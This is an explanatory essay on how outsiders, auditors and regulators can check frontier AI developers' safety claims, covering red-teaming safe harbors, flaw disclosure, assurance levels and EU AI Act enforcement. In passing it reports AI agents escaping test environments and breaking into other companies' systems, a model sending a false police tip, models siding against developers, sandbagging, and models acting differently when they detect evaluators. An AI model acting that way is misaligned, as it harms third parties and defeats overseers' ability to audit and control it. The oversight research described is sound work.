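The Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI in September 2026 required no testing. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it will assess each new model and assign it a risk tier for dangers including loss of control. The Midas Project looked for these tiers in the system cards of the next three major releases: the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. It found none and alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the system cards have no sections for the framework's risk categories.

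OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It said its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and the newer document explained how its practices fit particular regulations. The system cards do report results under the older framework. But the Midas Project objects that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control, the danger that OpenAI's own models had demonstrated in July by escaping a test environment.

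Anyone can open the three system cards and confirm that the tiers are missing. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI broke its promise, because it might have assigned tiers internally without publishing them. Even then, it might have violated SB 53, which requires a summary of catastrophic risk assessments with each new frontier model. The attorney general, unlike the Midas Project, could ask for the internal records.

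OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026 and rated it High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. It adds that developers write the standards by which they grade themselves. The public can therefore hold a company to the commitments it has made, but has little influence over a company that has made none.

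### Rules against testing

Anyone may read a system card, but testing a product's safeguards often breaks the developer's terms of service, which commonly forbid jailbreaks and attempts to produce harmful output, whatever the purpose. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* notes that researchers may not jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini even to study threats to US national security.

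*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist who was showing that it reproduced copyrighted pictures. Researchers could also be sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against unauthorized access to computers. Drawing on conversations with colleagues, the paper concludes that some researchers chose tamer subjects or shared their findings only with friends. It acknowledges that these conversations left out people who had been too worried to start. The true effect on research may therefore be larger, but nobody has measured it.

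The group proposed that developers make two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue anyone who did good-faith research and followed its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbor, it would try not to suspend these researchers' accounts, and would offer a transparent appeal if it did. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, avoid harming users, and usually keep the details confidential for an agreed period, typically 90 days. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic then were under their security research policies. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal in March 2024.

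One objection to the safe harbor is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that the legal protection would depend on what people did, so someone who used a jailbreak to commit fraud would get none. That works for lawsuits, which come afterward, but less well for account suspensions, which a company has to decide on while the suspicious requests are still coming in. The objection is also stronger now than in 2024, since OpenAI rates its newest models Critical for cyberattacks. The best solution in the proposal is to let universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. But this brings back some of the gatekeeping that the safe harbor was meant to remove, and an independent blogger might not be approved.

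Developers have given outside researchers only partial protection. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "academic model safety research" after seeing a draft of the proposal, but the scope was still unclear. In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs programs for reporting software flaws, introduced a standard safe harbor for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Organizations that adopt it promise not to take legal action against good-faith testers, and to support them if somebody else does. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* explains that the US Justice Department's 2022 policy of not prosecuting good-faith security researchers may not cover all AI research.

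CyberScoop found that OpenAI and Anthropic controlled outside testing more tightly. OpenAI picks the members of its testing network, some of whom take part for as little as five to ten hours a year. In its disclosure policy, Anthropic tells researchers not to reveal a vulnerability to anyone else without notice from the company, though it says it wants only to coordinate the timing. Neither arrangement gives the public the right described in the 2024 proposal, to test and publish without depending on the company's goodwill.

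### Where to report a flaw

A researcher who finds a flaw may not know whom to tell. At a workshop in October 2024, Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, contrasted AI research with conventional security testing, which has settled rules for disclosure. If a developer offers a model to other businesses, a flaw in the model affects every product built on it, so telling the developer alone may not be enough. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a system of "coordinated flaw disclosures" that Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented at the same workshop.

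In 2025, Longpre said that people who found an AI flaw usually kept quiet, emailed one company, or posted it on social media before anyone else could. He proposed a standard form with the details a company needs to reproduce the flaw and judge how urgent it is. A coordinator would then send the report to everyone who could help fix it. If one jailbreak worked on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the coordinator would notify all three, along with any companies that had built products on those models.

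Longpre also wanted legal protection and payment for people who report flaws. Google paid $12 million in one year to people who found conventional security flaws in its software, while AI developers had only begun to offer similar rewards. The system would help reviewers as well as engineers. A reader could compare a developer's claim that it had found no serious jailbreak with the dated reports that many other people had sent it. But somebody would have to publish at least the number and severity of the reports, and a company might prefer to keep them confidential.

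### Employees who speak out

Whistleblowers can give the rest of the public inside knowledge of unreleased models, discarded test results and arguments before a launch. They take a large personal risk. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million in equity at stake by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticize the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns.

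Most US whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the dangers that worry AI researchers involve no illegal act. SB 53 also protects some warnings about danger, but only if the risk meets the law's definition of catastrophic. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments also narrowed which employees qualify. If an OpenAI engineer had seen the warning signs in June 2026 and told the authorities that a model might break into another company's systems, the engineer might have had no protection, because the break-in that followed fell far below the catastrophic threshold.

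The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Federal employees already have protection under that standard. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill and extended it to contractors. Sayidali and colleagues, who favor the proposal, think it still leaves gaps.

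Even with good protection, whistleblowers make poor routine reviewers. They come forward only when something troubles them enough to risk their careers, so a year without a whistleblower is weak evidence that a company is behaving well. Their claims may also be hard to confirm without the documents.

### What the public cannot check

Unless a whistleblower comes forward, the public sees only what a company releases. Nobody outside OpenAI could have tested the research prototype that helped break into Hugging Face. Outsiders also cannot normally use a commercial model without its safeguards, so they cannot test what a thief who stole the weights could do with it. When a chatbot refuses to explain how to grow a virus, outsiders cannot tell whether the model is unable to explain it or a filter blocked the answer. Claims about internal process and security are even harder for the public to check,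 because they concern records and equipment that no customer uses.

Public testing also comes late. The Youth AI Safety Institute's results came out 50 days after ChatGPT for Teens launched, and teenagers were using the product in the meantime. If a model could help someone cause mass deaths, finding that out after release might be useless.

Some evidence should stay private. To let others repeat a test of biological weapons knowledge, a researcher would have to publish the questions and the correct answers, which could teach people the knowledge being tested. Publishing a working jailbreak is dangerous at least until the developer has fixed it. The public can debate in general terms whether such a test was well designed, but somebody with permission to see the details has to check the results.

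### Checking the other reviewers

These limits are good reasons to have auditors or government inspectors as well. Supporters of public review can agree, but reply that somebody has to check the claims of auditors and inspectors too. If an auditor wrongly certified that ChatGPT's alerts to parents worked, a journalist with two accounts could discover the error in an afternoon. An auditor who knows this has a reason to be careful. If the public catches an auditor in a mistake about something anyone can test, customers also have grounds to doubt what that auditor says about matters they cannot see, such as the security of the model's weights.

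The public also needs to watch regulators, because they may fail to act. Diakopoulos argues that audits produce information that other people have to understand and use, so an audit alone does not guarantee accountability. The Midas Project gave California's attorney general a specific allegation, citing three releases and a document to compare them with. If the attorney general ignores it, voters and reporters can ask why.

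How well public review works depends on what regulators and auditors publish, so some proposals specify what a public audit summary must contain. A journalist can test a claim that parents receive an alert within an hour of their child sending a suicidal message, but not a summary that says only that the safeguards were "adequate".

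## The case for independent auditors

A developer can show an outsider records that it would never publish, if the outsider keeps them secret. Financial auditors already work this way. They read a company's private accounts and publish an opinion that investors rely on. Brundage and colleagues want a similar profession for frontier AI.

Their paper came out in January 2026 with 48 authors, alongside the launch of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit co-founded by Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as a think tank that will run pilot audits to show what is feasible and leave routine auditing to others. Some of the paper's other authors work for METR, Apollo Research and similar groups, which could expect more business if audits became standard. The number of authors is therefore weak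 evidence for the proposal, and the paper notes that they do not all endorse every claim.

### Four premises

The argument starts from confidentiality. The public cannot test models that a company keeps to itself or offers only to selected customers, and some of the evidence would be dangerous to publish. The incidents of summer 2026 support this, because the warning signs before the Hugging Face breach were in OpenAI's own alerts and logs.

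The evidence also takes expertise to read. Most customers would learn nothing from a million words of transcript from an AI agent. Auditors have to understand AI evaluation, computer security and corporate governance, and for some questions they also need a specialist in a field such as biological weapons.

Developers have the access and expertise to review their own safety claims, but they have a conflict of interest. They decide whether a product is too dangerous to release while competing to release it first, which puts pressure on safety staff to narrow their tests or approve a launch early. Even honest staff can talk themselves out of their doubts when everyone around them agrees. An auditor who works with several companies can bring a fresh view and notice when one of them lacks a safeguard that the others use. As evidence that outsiders help, Brundage and colleagues cite tests by the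 UK and US governments' AI institutes, which found problems that developers fixed before release. These tests are good evidence for outside review, but public employees carried them out, not independent auditors.

The case for *private* auditors therefore rests on the last premise, that governments have too few staff and move too slowly. Brundage and colleagues argue that most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and to adapt as fast as the industry does. They also don't want any single institution to hold all the oversight power. Governments would set minimum standards, accredit auditors and punish negligent ones, but private organizations would do the auditing.

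The weakest premise is probably that governments can't examine every frontier developer in depth and keep doing so. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) with bringing top technical talent into government, despite paying less than the private sector, and with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. The weakness they identify is that AISI cannot legally compel a company to share its models and depends on developers' goodwill. A private auditor is in the same position unless a law or a contract gives it more power. Still, one successful institute doesn't show that governments could sustain this depth of review for every frontier developer.

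The paper also makes a commercial argument. A hospital or bank that wants to use a model cannot investigate its developer, but hundreds of buyers could rely on the same audit, and insurers could use it to set prices. Without audits, a careless developer can make the same safety claims as a careful one at lower cost, which gives it a commercial advantage. These commercial pressures give some developers a reason to hire auditors voluntarily. They would have little effect on a developer that sells nothing to businesses. Brundage and colleagues name Safe Superintelligence Inc. as a company that does not prioritize business customers.

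### Why audit the whole company?

Most outside reviews so far have examined a model. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company that makes it, and they describe four ways a partial audit's findings can be correct and still mislead people about the company.

*Portfolio blindness* means examining the most visible or best-behaved system and overlooking a riskier one. A developer has many models at any time, including research prototypes, previews for partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Even a flawless audit of the public version of ChatGPT in June 2026 would have revealed nothing about the unreleased prototype that helped break into Hugging Face in July.

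Apollo Research argued in July that auditors can make a similar mistake with a single model. It said a tendency to scheme against the developer may appear partway through training and then disappear from view before the final version, which is the one everybody tests. Mint Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an experiment in which Apollo took versions from different stages of an OpenAI training run that had no safety training, gave each some further training on synthetic documents, and compared them. In one scenario about breaking a promise, an earlier version sided with the grader against the developer's wishes 40% of the time, and a later version did so 87% of the time. Versions of the same model can evidently behave very differently, but the bad behavior increased in this case, so the experiment doesn't show that training hides it.

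The second danger is *configuration drift*, where the system changes after the audit or the auditors test a setup that customers never used. The company can keep the same weights but relax a filter, give the model a new tool or send some users' requests to a different model. Any of these changes could make a system unsafe a month after it passed its audit.

Components that are safe on their own can also combine into an unsafe system, a problem the paper calls *non-compositional safety*. Suppose a model refuses to write malware when asked in a chat. A program could still ask it for ten harmless-looking fragments in separate conversations and join them. Conversely, strong controls around a model with alarming abilities can keep the risk low. In both cases, testing the model alone gives the wrong answer about the system's safety.

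Finally, a company may protect its product much better than its model weights. Brundage and colleagues call this a *boundary mismatch*. An auditor who attacks the public service may find good passwords, rate limits and monitoring, even though the servers that store the weights are much easier to enter. If thieves took the weights, none of those protections would matter. The concern is realistic, since at least two frontier developers have already had research-related intellectual property stolen.

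### The four assurance levels

Auditing everything would be slow and expensive, so the AI Assurance Levels (AALs) let auditors do less where less is at stake. At higher levels, auditors take less on trust. The costs and dates below are the paper's estimates from January 2026, and Brundage and colleagues attach "very high uncertainty" to the costs.

| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | Expected readiness |
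|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already achievable |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months, at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, if major investment began soon |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, on the same condition |

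At **AAL-1**, auditors examine one system. They query several versions of the model, with its safety filters on and off, and see a few internal documents. They run their own private tests for dangerous abilities, make a limited attempt to break the safeguards, and interview key staff about who is responsible for what. They might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Auditors at this level can find abilities that show up under standard tests, basic failures of safeguards, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents, but they cannot find abilities that take great skill to draw out, staff who ignore the documented procedure, or a model the company never mentioned.

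An **AAL-2** audit also covers the company's practices. Auditors get gray-box access to the main systems, samples of the training and testing logs, records of past incidents, and the company's unredacted safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They rerun some of the company's tests, attack the safeguards at length, and look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. They also compare statistical signatures to confirm that the model they tested is the one customers are using. Auditors would typically conclude that they reproduced the company's capability results and that staff followed the release procedure for this model. AAL-2 can expose sloppiness, selective reporting of good results, and gaps between policy and practice, but it can miss problems in areas the auditors did not sample.

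An AAL-2 auditor who read OpenAI's escalation records in early July 2026 would have had a good chance of finding the June 27 alert and the decision to let the test continue. Anthropic's 2026 break-ins would have been much harder to find. The company initially found three among its 141,006 test runs. If each appeared in a single run, a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 2% chance of including any of them.

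At **AAL-3**, auditors stay for years and may examine any system, process or decision. They have white-box access to every model, monitor deployments and computing power automatically, and review major decisions as the company makes them. They could conclude that no undisclosed training run had exceeded an agreed size. They should catch most concealment and corner-cutting, but a company could still deceive them by tampering with the monitoring equipment or colluding with several other parties.

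**AAL-4** assumes that a company with ample resources is actively trying to cheat. Several audit teams, chosen independently of one another, make unannounced inspections. Hardware supplies cryptographic proof of what it is running, and inspectors take sample chips apart to look for tampering. The auditors might confirm that a company had obeyed limits on training a model for dangerous tasks, even if it had tried to evade the checks. They could detect fairly small hidden training runs and secret copies of a model without safeguards. An entirely new evasion technique or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography could still defeat the checks. Brundage and colleagues intend AAL-4 for uses as demanding as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

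### Mistakes and lies

Only AAL-3 and AAL-4 are meant to deal with deliberate deception. Auditors who read enough of a careless company's records will find some of its mistakes, but a dishonest company can choose which records to hand over. At AAL-1 the auditors mostly accept what the company tells them. At AAL-2 they check much more for themselves, but they still assume that their samples are representative and that nobody is deliberately misleading them.

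To catch a lie, auditors need a way to notice that something is missing. One method is compute accounting. Suppose a company runs 100,000 chips for 30 days, or three million chip-days. If reliable logs explain 2.7 million of these, the remaining 300,000 would have been enough for a month-long training run on 10,000 chips. The auditors can demand an explanation even if they have never heard of such a run. This works only if they know how many chips the company has and can trust the logs, which is why the method belongs to the upper levels. It would not catch an employee who carried the model weights out of a data center on a USB stick. For cases like that, Brundage and colleagues suggest paying bounties to whistleblowers.

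For now, the paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. If every developer followed this advice, the audits would make honest companies more careful, but a company that tried to deceive its auditors would have a good chance of succeeding.

### Progress since January 2026

According to the paper's timetable, AAL-2 audits should have become possible by the middle of 2026, given investment in standard methods and in protecting trade secrets. Methods of protecting secrets have improved. A company that lets auditors test its model over the internet can see their questions and might train later models on them. If it gives the auditors the weights instead, it risks losing its most valuable property. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test by Google DeepMind,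 AVERI and others that avoided both problems.

The weights and the encrypted questions were loaded into a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. Both sides approved the software in advance, and the hardware then proved that it was running that software. Google did not want to reveal all of its code. Mint Research says the system let Google hide some sections if they could use only approved functions and had no network access, so AVERI could accept code it could not read. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the model's answers, and it sent Google a confidential report. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* contrasts this with a 2024 trial in which Anthropic and AISI had no real secrets to protect,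 because they used GPT-2, an old public model, and a public dataset.

The pilot used only Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the cheapest model in its family, which fit on a single chip. Some of Google's code went unchecked because adapting it would have taken too much engineering, and Google's own services helped verify the enclave. AVERI therefore still had to trust Google to some extent. The extra computing cost was under 5%, and legal agreements and code review took most of the effort. The pilot removed one obstacle to an AAL-2 audit, but it was not itself such an audit because it did not include the required safety cases, logs and staff interviews.

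Newer cost evidence suggests that the January figures may be too low. After the Hugging Face breach, METR investigated the behavior of OpenAI's agents. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, report that the team spent roughly $400,000 on API credits, mostly to have AI models read about 1,300 transcripts and a huge number of message fragments. An investigation of one incident is not an audit, and METR might have been able to spend less. But the computing bill alone was within the January range for a complete AAL-1 engagement.

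Auditors may soon get much deeper access at Anthropic. On September 12, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier developers. Those at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish, subject to some redactions. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports critics' fears that evaluators would become too friendly with the staff they work beside. The proposed access would come close to AAL-3, but the hope of having AAL-3 ready by early 2027 looks optimistic because the best published method for protecting a model's secrets has so far worked only on a small model.

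### Can tests certify that a model is safe?

In October 2024, AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* called the science "too nascent" for evaluations to certify a system as safe. One reason was that it is hard to find the upper limit of what a model can do, and AISI admitted that its own methods were still far from finding it. Because it also had to work fast, AISI began with automated tests that took a few days but had low accuracy, and moved on to slower tests with human experts only when something looked worrying. If the quick tests missed a danger, nobody would run the slower ones, and AISI listed this as an unsolved problem.

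AISI and its foreign counterparts have since begun to standardize their methods. In 2026, their international network completed its first best-practice guidance for outside evaluators, according to AISI (2026). Under the network's agreed principles, evaluators should report their methods in enough detail for others to replicate the results, and state the uncertainties when they use those results to support claims about the real world. In October, AISI also published its view of the technical practices that frontier developers most urgently need. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) describes it as a response to gaps in how companies train and evaluate models. This work is meant to make measurements more reliable, which is still a long way from certifying that a model is safe.

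Safety tests can themselves be dangerous. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute's AI agents took "sustained action against real people" during a test of their hacking skills. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring, and resumed most of the work around the start of October. If a well-funded government institute can lose control of a test, a new private auditor could also do so.

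Models may also behave differently for an auditor. In August, the nonprofit lab Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be an AI company employee. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognized the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that newer models no longer show this, so the effect is harder to spot. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample what a model does when it doesn't detect that anyone is watching. Steinhardt objects that this finds problems only after they have begun.

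These are serious objections to an auditor certifying a model as safe, but they matter much less when the auditor only checks what a developer has claimed. AISI itself recommended independent evaluations for that purpose in the same 2024 document. An auditor can also check some claims without testing the model. Records and interviews can show whether a company left out unfavorable test results or released a model before its safety committee had met.

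A harder objection to answer is that auditors need a standard to audit against, and existing laws contain few substantive ones. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organizations that includes AVERI, has published a first standard, AEF-1, which covers matters such as evaluators' independence and access. Brundage considers it only an early "bronze standard". Until a better standard exists, auditors will mostly check whether companies follow their own policies, so a company with weak policies could pass easily.

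### Are there enough auditors?

Chiodo argues that an audit team needs expertise in each role on the development team, because only someone with that expertise can judge the work. Few people have it, and many of them work for or own shares in frontier developers. The trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and Chamber of Progress cited the shortage in arguing against Illinois' audit law, saying that certified auditors, methods and standards did not yet exist. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* replies that the audits do not begin until 2028, and that the requirement itself will encourage people to enter the field.

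Brundage and colleagues don't expect one organization to supply every skill, so they propose that a lead auditor take responsibility for the whole audit and hire specialists for parts of it, such as a security firm to try to break into the company's network. They also propose accrediting auditors and training academics, who have many of the necessary technical skills and could use the income. A small firm might still refuse to audit the riskiest systems, where audits matter most, because a lawsuit could cost it far more than the audit would earn. They therefore suggest limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice.

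AI could do some of the reading, as it did for METR, but METR warned in its report that the AI agents it relied on were often unreliable. METR also depended on OpenAI for computing capacity and had to ask the company to raise its limit from 40 million tokens (pieces of text) per minute to 400 million. An auditor who uses AI models to save labor has to check those models too, and if they come from the company under audit, it is hard to call the result fully independent.

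A legal deadline would probably bring more people into the field, as NYU Stern expects, but it could also bring in bad auditors. Brundage, who supports audit requirements in some circumstances, worries about "zillions of low-grade audits" from firms trying to meet unrealistic deadlines and make a profit. The shortage is therefore a better reason to begin with the few most advanced developers than to not begin at all.

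### Findings that go out of date

An audit that is accurate when it ends can be misleading within weeks. Anthropic published system cards for one pair of models in September 2026 and for their successors in November, so an audit lasting several months could easily finish after the model it examined had been replaced.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors check different things on different schedules. They could examine a company's governance and safety culture once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review, and software would continuously monitor filters, tools and model behavior for changes. Each finding would list the conditions on which it depends, such as the model version and the safety settings. A change in any of those conditions would automatically suspend or downgrade the certificate until the auditors had looked again.

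That answer works well for an AAL-3 audit, which includes continuous monitoring. It works much less well at AAL-1, where the auditors leave after a few weeks and may never learn that the company has changed a filter. There is also no agreement yet on how large a change should count. If every small update suspended the certificate, customers would soon ignore the warnings, but a looser rule might let a dangerous change through.

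### What readers take an audit to mean

Financial auditors have long struggled with what they call the expectations gap. Many people believe that a clean audit guarantees there was no fraud, but auditors promise less than that. AI audits could easily create the same misunderstanding. An auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence of one kind of dangerous ability, and the developer might then advertise the model as "independently audited for safety".

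The paper's remedy is for every report to state the assurance level, the scope, and anything the auditors left out and why. The company could publish a summary, with the auditor's statement that it is fair. This should help insurers and large customers, who have reason to read the report, but it will probably do less for everyone else. "AAL-1" sounds like a grade, and a newspaper reader would have no reason to suspect that it means the auditors largely relied on what the company told them.

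The August pilot shows how easily accurate statements about an evaluation can give the wrong impression. Google DeepMind announced a double-blind evaluation of a "frontier class" model and hoped the method would help the industry build safer and more trusted systems. AVERI published no safety score, because the purpose was to test the method. A casual reader could still conclude that independent experts had checked Gemini and found it safe.

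A company may not fix the problems its auditors find. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who formerly worked on responsible AI at Meta, warns that outside testing alone will not make frontier models safe, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). An auditor can tell a company's board that the model weights are poorly guarded, but the board can leave them that way unless a regulator, an insurer or a large customer insists on a repair.

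## The case for government inspectors

A company that ignores an auditor's warning about poorly secured model weights may lose a certificate and some customers, but a government could fine the company or stop it from selling the model. Supporters of government inspection argue that private auditors, however skilled, cannot make up for lacking this power. A private auditor sees only what the developer has agreed to show and can only give advice.

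### What only a state can do

The power to demand documents matters most when a developer claims to have reported all its results. Take the developer that published only the lowest of its five scores on a biological weapons test. If it lies to an auditor about the other four runs, it has usually broken a contract at worst. But where the law punishes incomplete answers to an official request, leaving those runs out of the answer is illegal, even if the model turns out to be harmless.

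Governments also know things about weapons and cyberattacks that they will not tell a private firm. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues write in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that private organizations find it hard to do large-scale work with classified material, and cannot do it at all with the most sensitive material. But they warn against overstating this, because many useful biology tests need no security clearance, such as testing whether a model can help a novice fix a failed laboratory procedure. They also want public bodies to do more where preventing a particular harm is especially important, because private testers who depend on repeat business from AI companies have a reason to be lenient.

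Officials also answer to elected politicians, while an audit firm has no such duty to explain itself to the public. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, the public knows how many people work in the EU's AI Office partly because a Polish member of the European Parliament asked. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that in August, Congress started asking why the US government's AI testing center had stopped publishing its reports.

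### The European Commission's powers since August 2026

The European Union has gone furthest in giving officials these powers. The European Commission, the EU's executive, began enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office on August 2, 2026. The rules apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based.

Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may demand the documents the Act requires a developer to keep and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. If that information is insufficient, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model after consulting a board of member states' representatives. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a "systemic risk", a danger of large-scale harm, for instance after an alert from its panel of scientific experts. The Commission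 may appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations.

In July the Commission adopted *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets detailed rules on how much the testers may see. The Commission can ask for the weights, the source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model, including "all levels of access granted to employees". As written, this goes well beyond the gray-box access of an AAL-2 audit. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the testers do, which would help keep the test questions secret from the developer, as encryption did in the double-blind pilot.

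The Commission may request safeguards if an evaluation gives it serious grounds for concern about a systemic risk. Article 93 also lets it request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the company offers to fix the problem itself, the Commission can make that commitment legally binding, so the company can't quietly drop it from its next safety framework.

The fines are much larger than California's. *Article 101* sets a ceiling of 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that is $600 million, or 600 times the maximum under SB 53. The Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's substantive rules, refuses access to a model, or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, says in The Next Web's *The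 EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that obstruction "is finable on its own". The Commission can therefore punish a company for withholding evidence without proving that its model is dangerous.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Commission can keep a model off the market. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, told MLex (2026) that it cannot, and that fines are its strongest power. Article 93 partly supports him, because it only lets the Commission "request" a restriction, although a company that refuses risks a fine. But under the July regulation, the Commission may order interim measures, including a block on the model's release, in an urgent case with a risk of serious damage if the company appears at first sight to have broken the Act. A company would probably argue in court that a procedural regulation cannot turn a power to request into a power to order,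 and no court has yet ruled on this.

Scannell also doubts that a restriction would help if the model stayed available on the internet. That is a serious problem for open-weight models, because users keep the copies they have downloaded. But a company that runs its model on its own servers could cut off most European customers quickly.

### The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The incidents of summer 2026 are the first real test of these powers. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that Commission officials said on July 31, two days before enforcement began, that they were in talks with the two companies. By early September the Commission had sent selected developers its first formal requests for information about security, asking how they protected their models from theft by people or other AI systems. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI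 Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), it also asked what access they gave outside evaluators and how they followed up the evaluators' safety recommendations. A company that expects to be asked about its follow-up has more reason to act on those recommendations.

OpenAI and Anthropic had both handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). If that report is right, it is good evidence for compulsory powers, because two companies that had already disclosed a lot still hadn't given the regulator the information it wanted.

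On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies. Opening an investigation would not mean that either company had broken the law. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine the Commission imposes.

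### Does the AI Act cover research?

Both companies may have a defense, because the Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market or into service. An explanatory passage in the Act, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, extends the exclusion to "product-oriented" work, so it covers companies as well as universities. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, and one of them was a model OpenAI never intended to release.

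But the exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions", according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The models affected real systems, though the companies can reply that they meant to run a simulation and that an accident is not a real-world test.

The Commission told MLex that using a model internally, including for this kind of testing, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, objected that this left too much legal uncertainty. He wants the law updated if the exemption turns out to be as broad as the companies might hope. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argues that the existing Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent escapes into the real world.

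In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a legal analysis from Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) writes that the Act arguably applies once a company deploys a model internally, meaning that it makes the model available for its own use, such as writing code or helping train other models. The exception is a model that the company developed and uses solely for scientific research. Testing before internal deployment would fall outside the Act. On this reading, OpenAI has a fairly good defense for a prototype that it was only testing.

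The defense is weaker for a model that OpenAI was preparing to sell. Pistillo points out that if the Act covers a high-risk model, its developer may have to assess and reduce the risks throughout development, including before release. Bloomberg's sources seem to have had something similar in mind when they said, as Stanciuc reports, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exclusion also appears to end once a model is on the market. Claude Haiku 4.5 had been on sale since 2025 when it sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, so Anthropic would find it hard to call that pre-release testing.

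Whether the Act covers research will affect which safety claims European inspectors can check. OpenAI's 35-second claim, for example, concerns research jobs. If the Act does not cover research, the Commission may have no right to see the records of past halts, even though it could demand the weights of a model already on sale.

### Access by agreement in Britain and the United States

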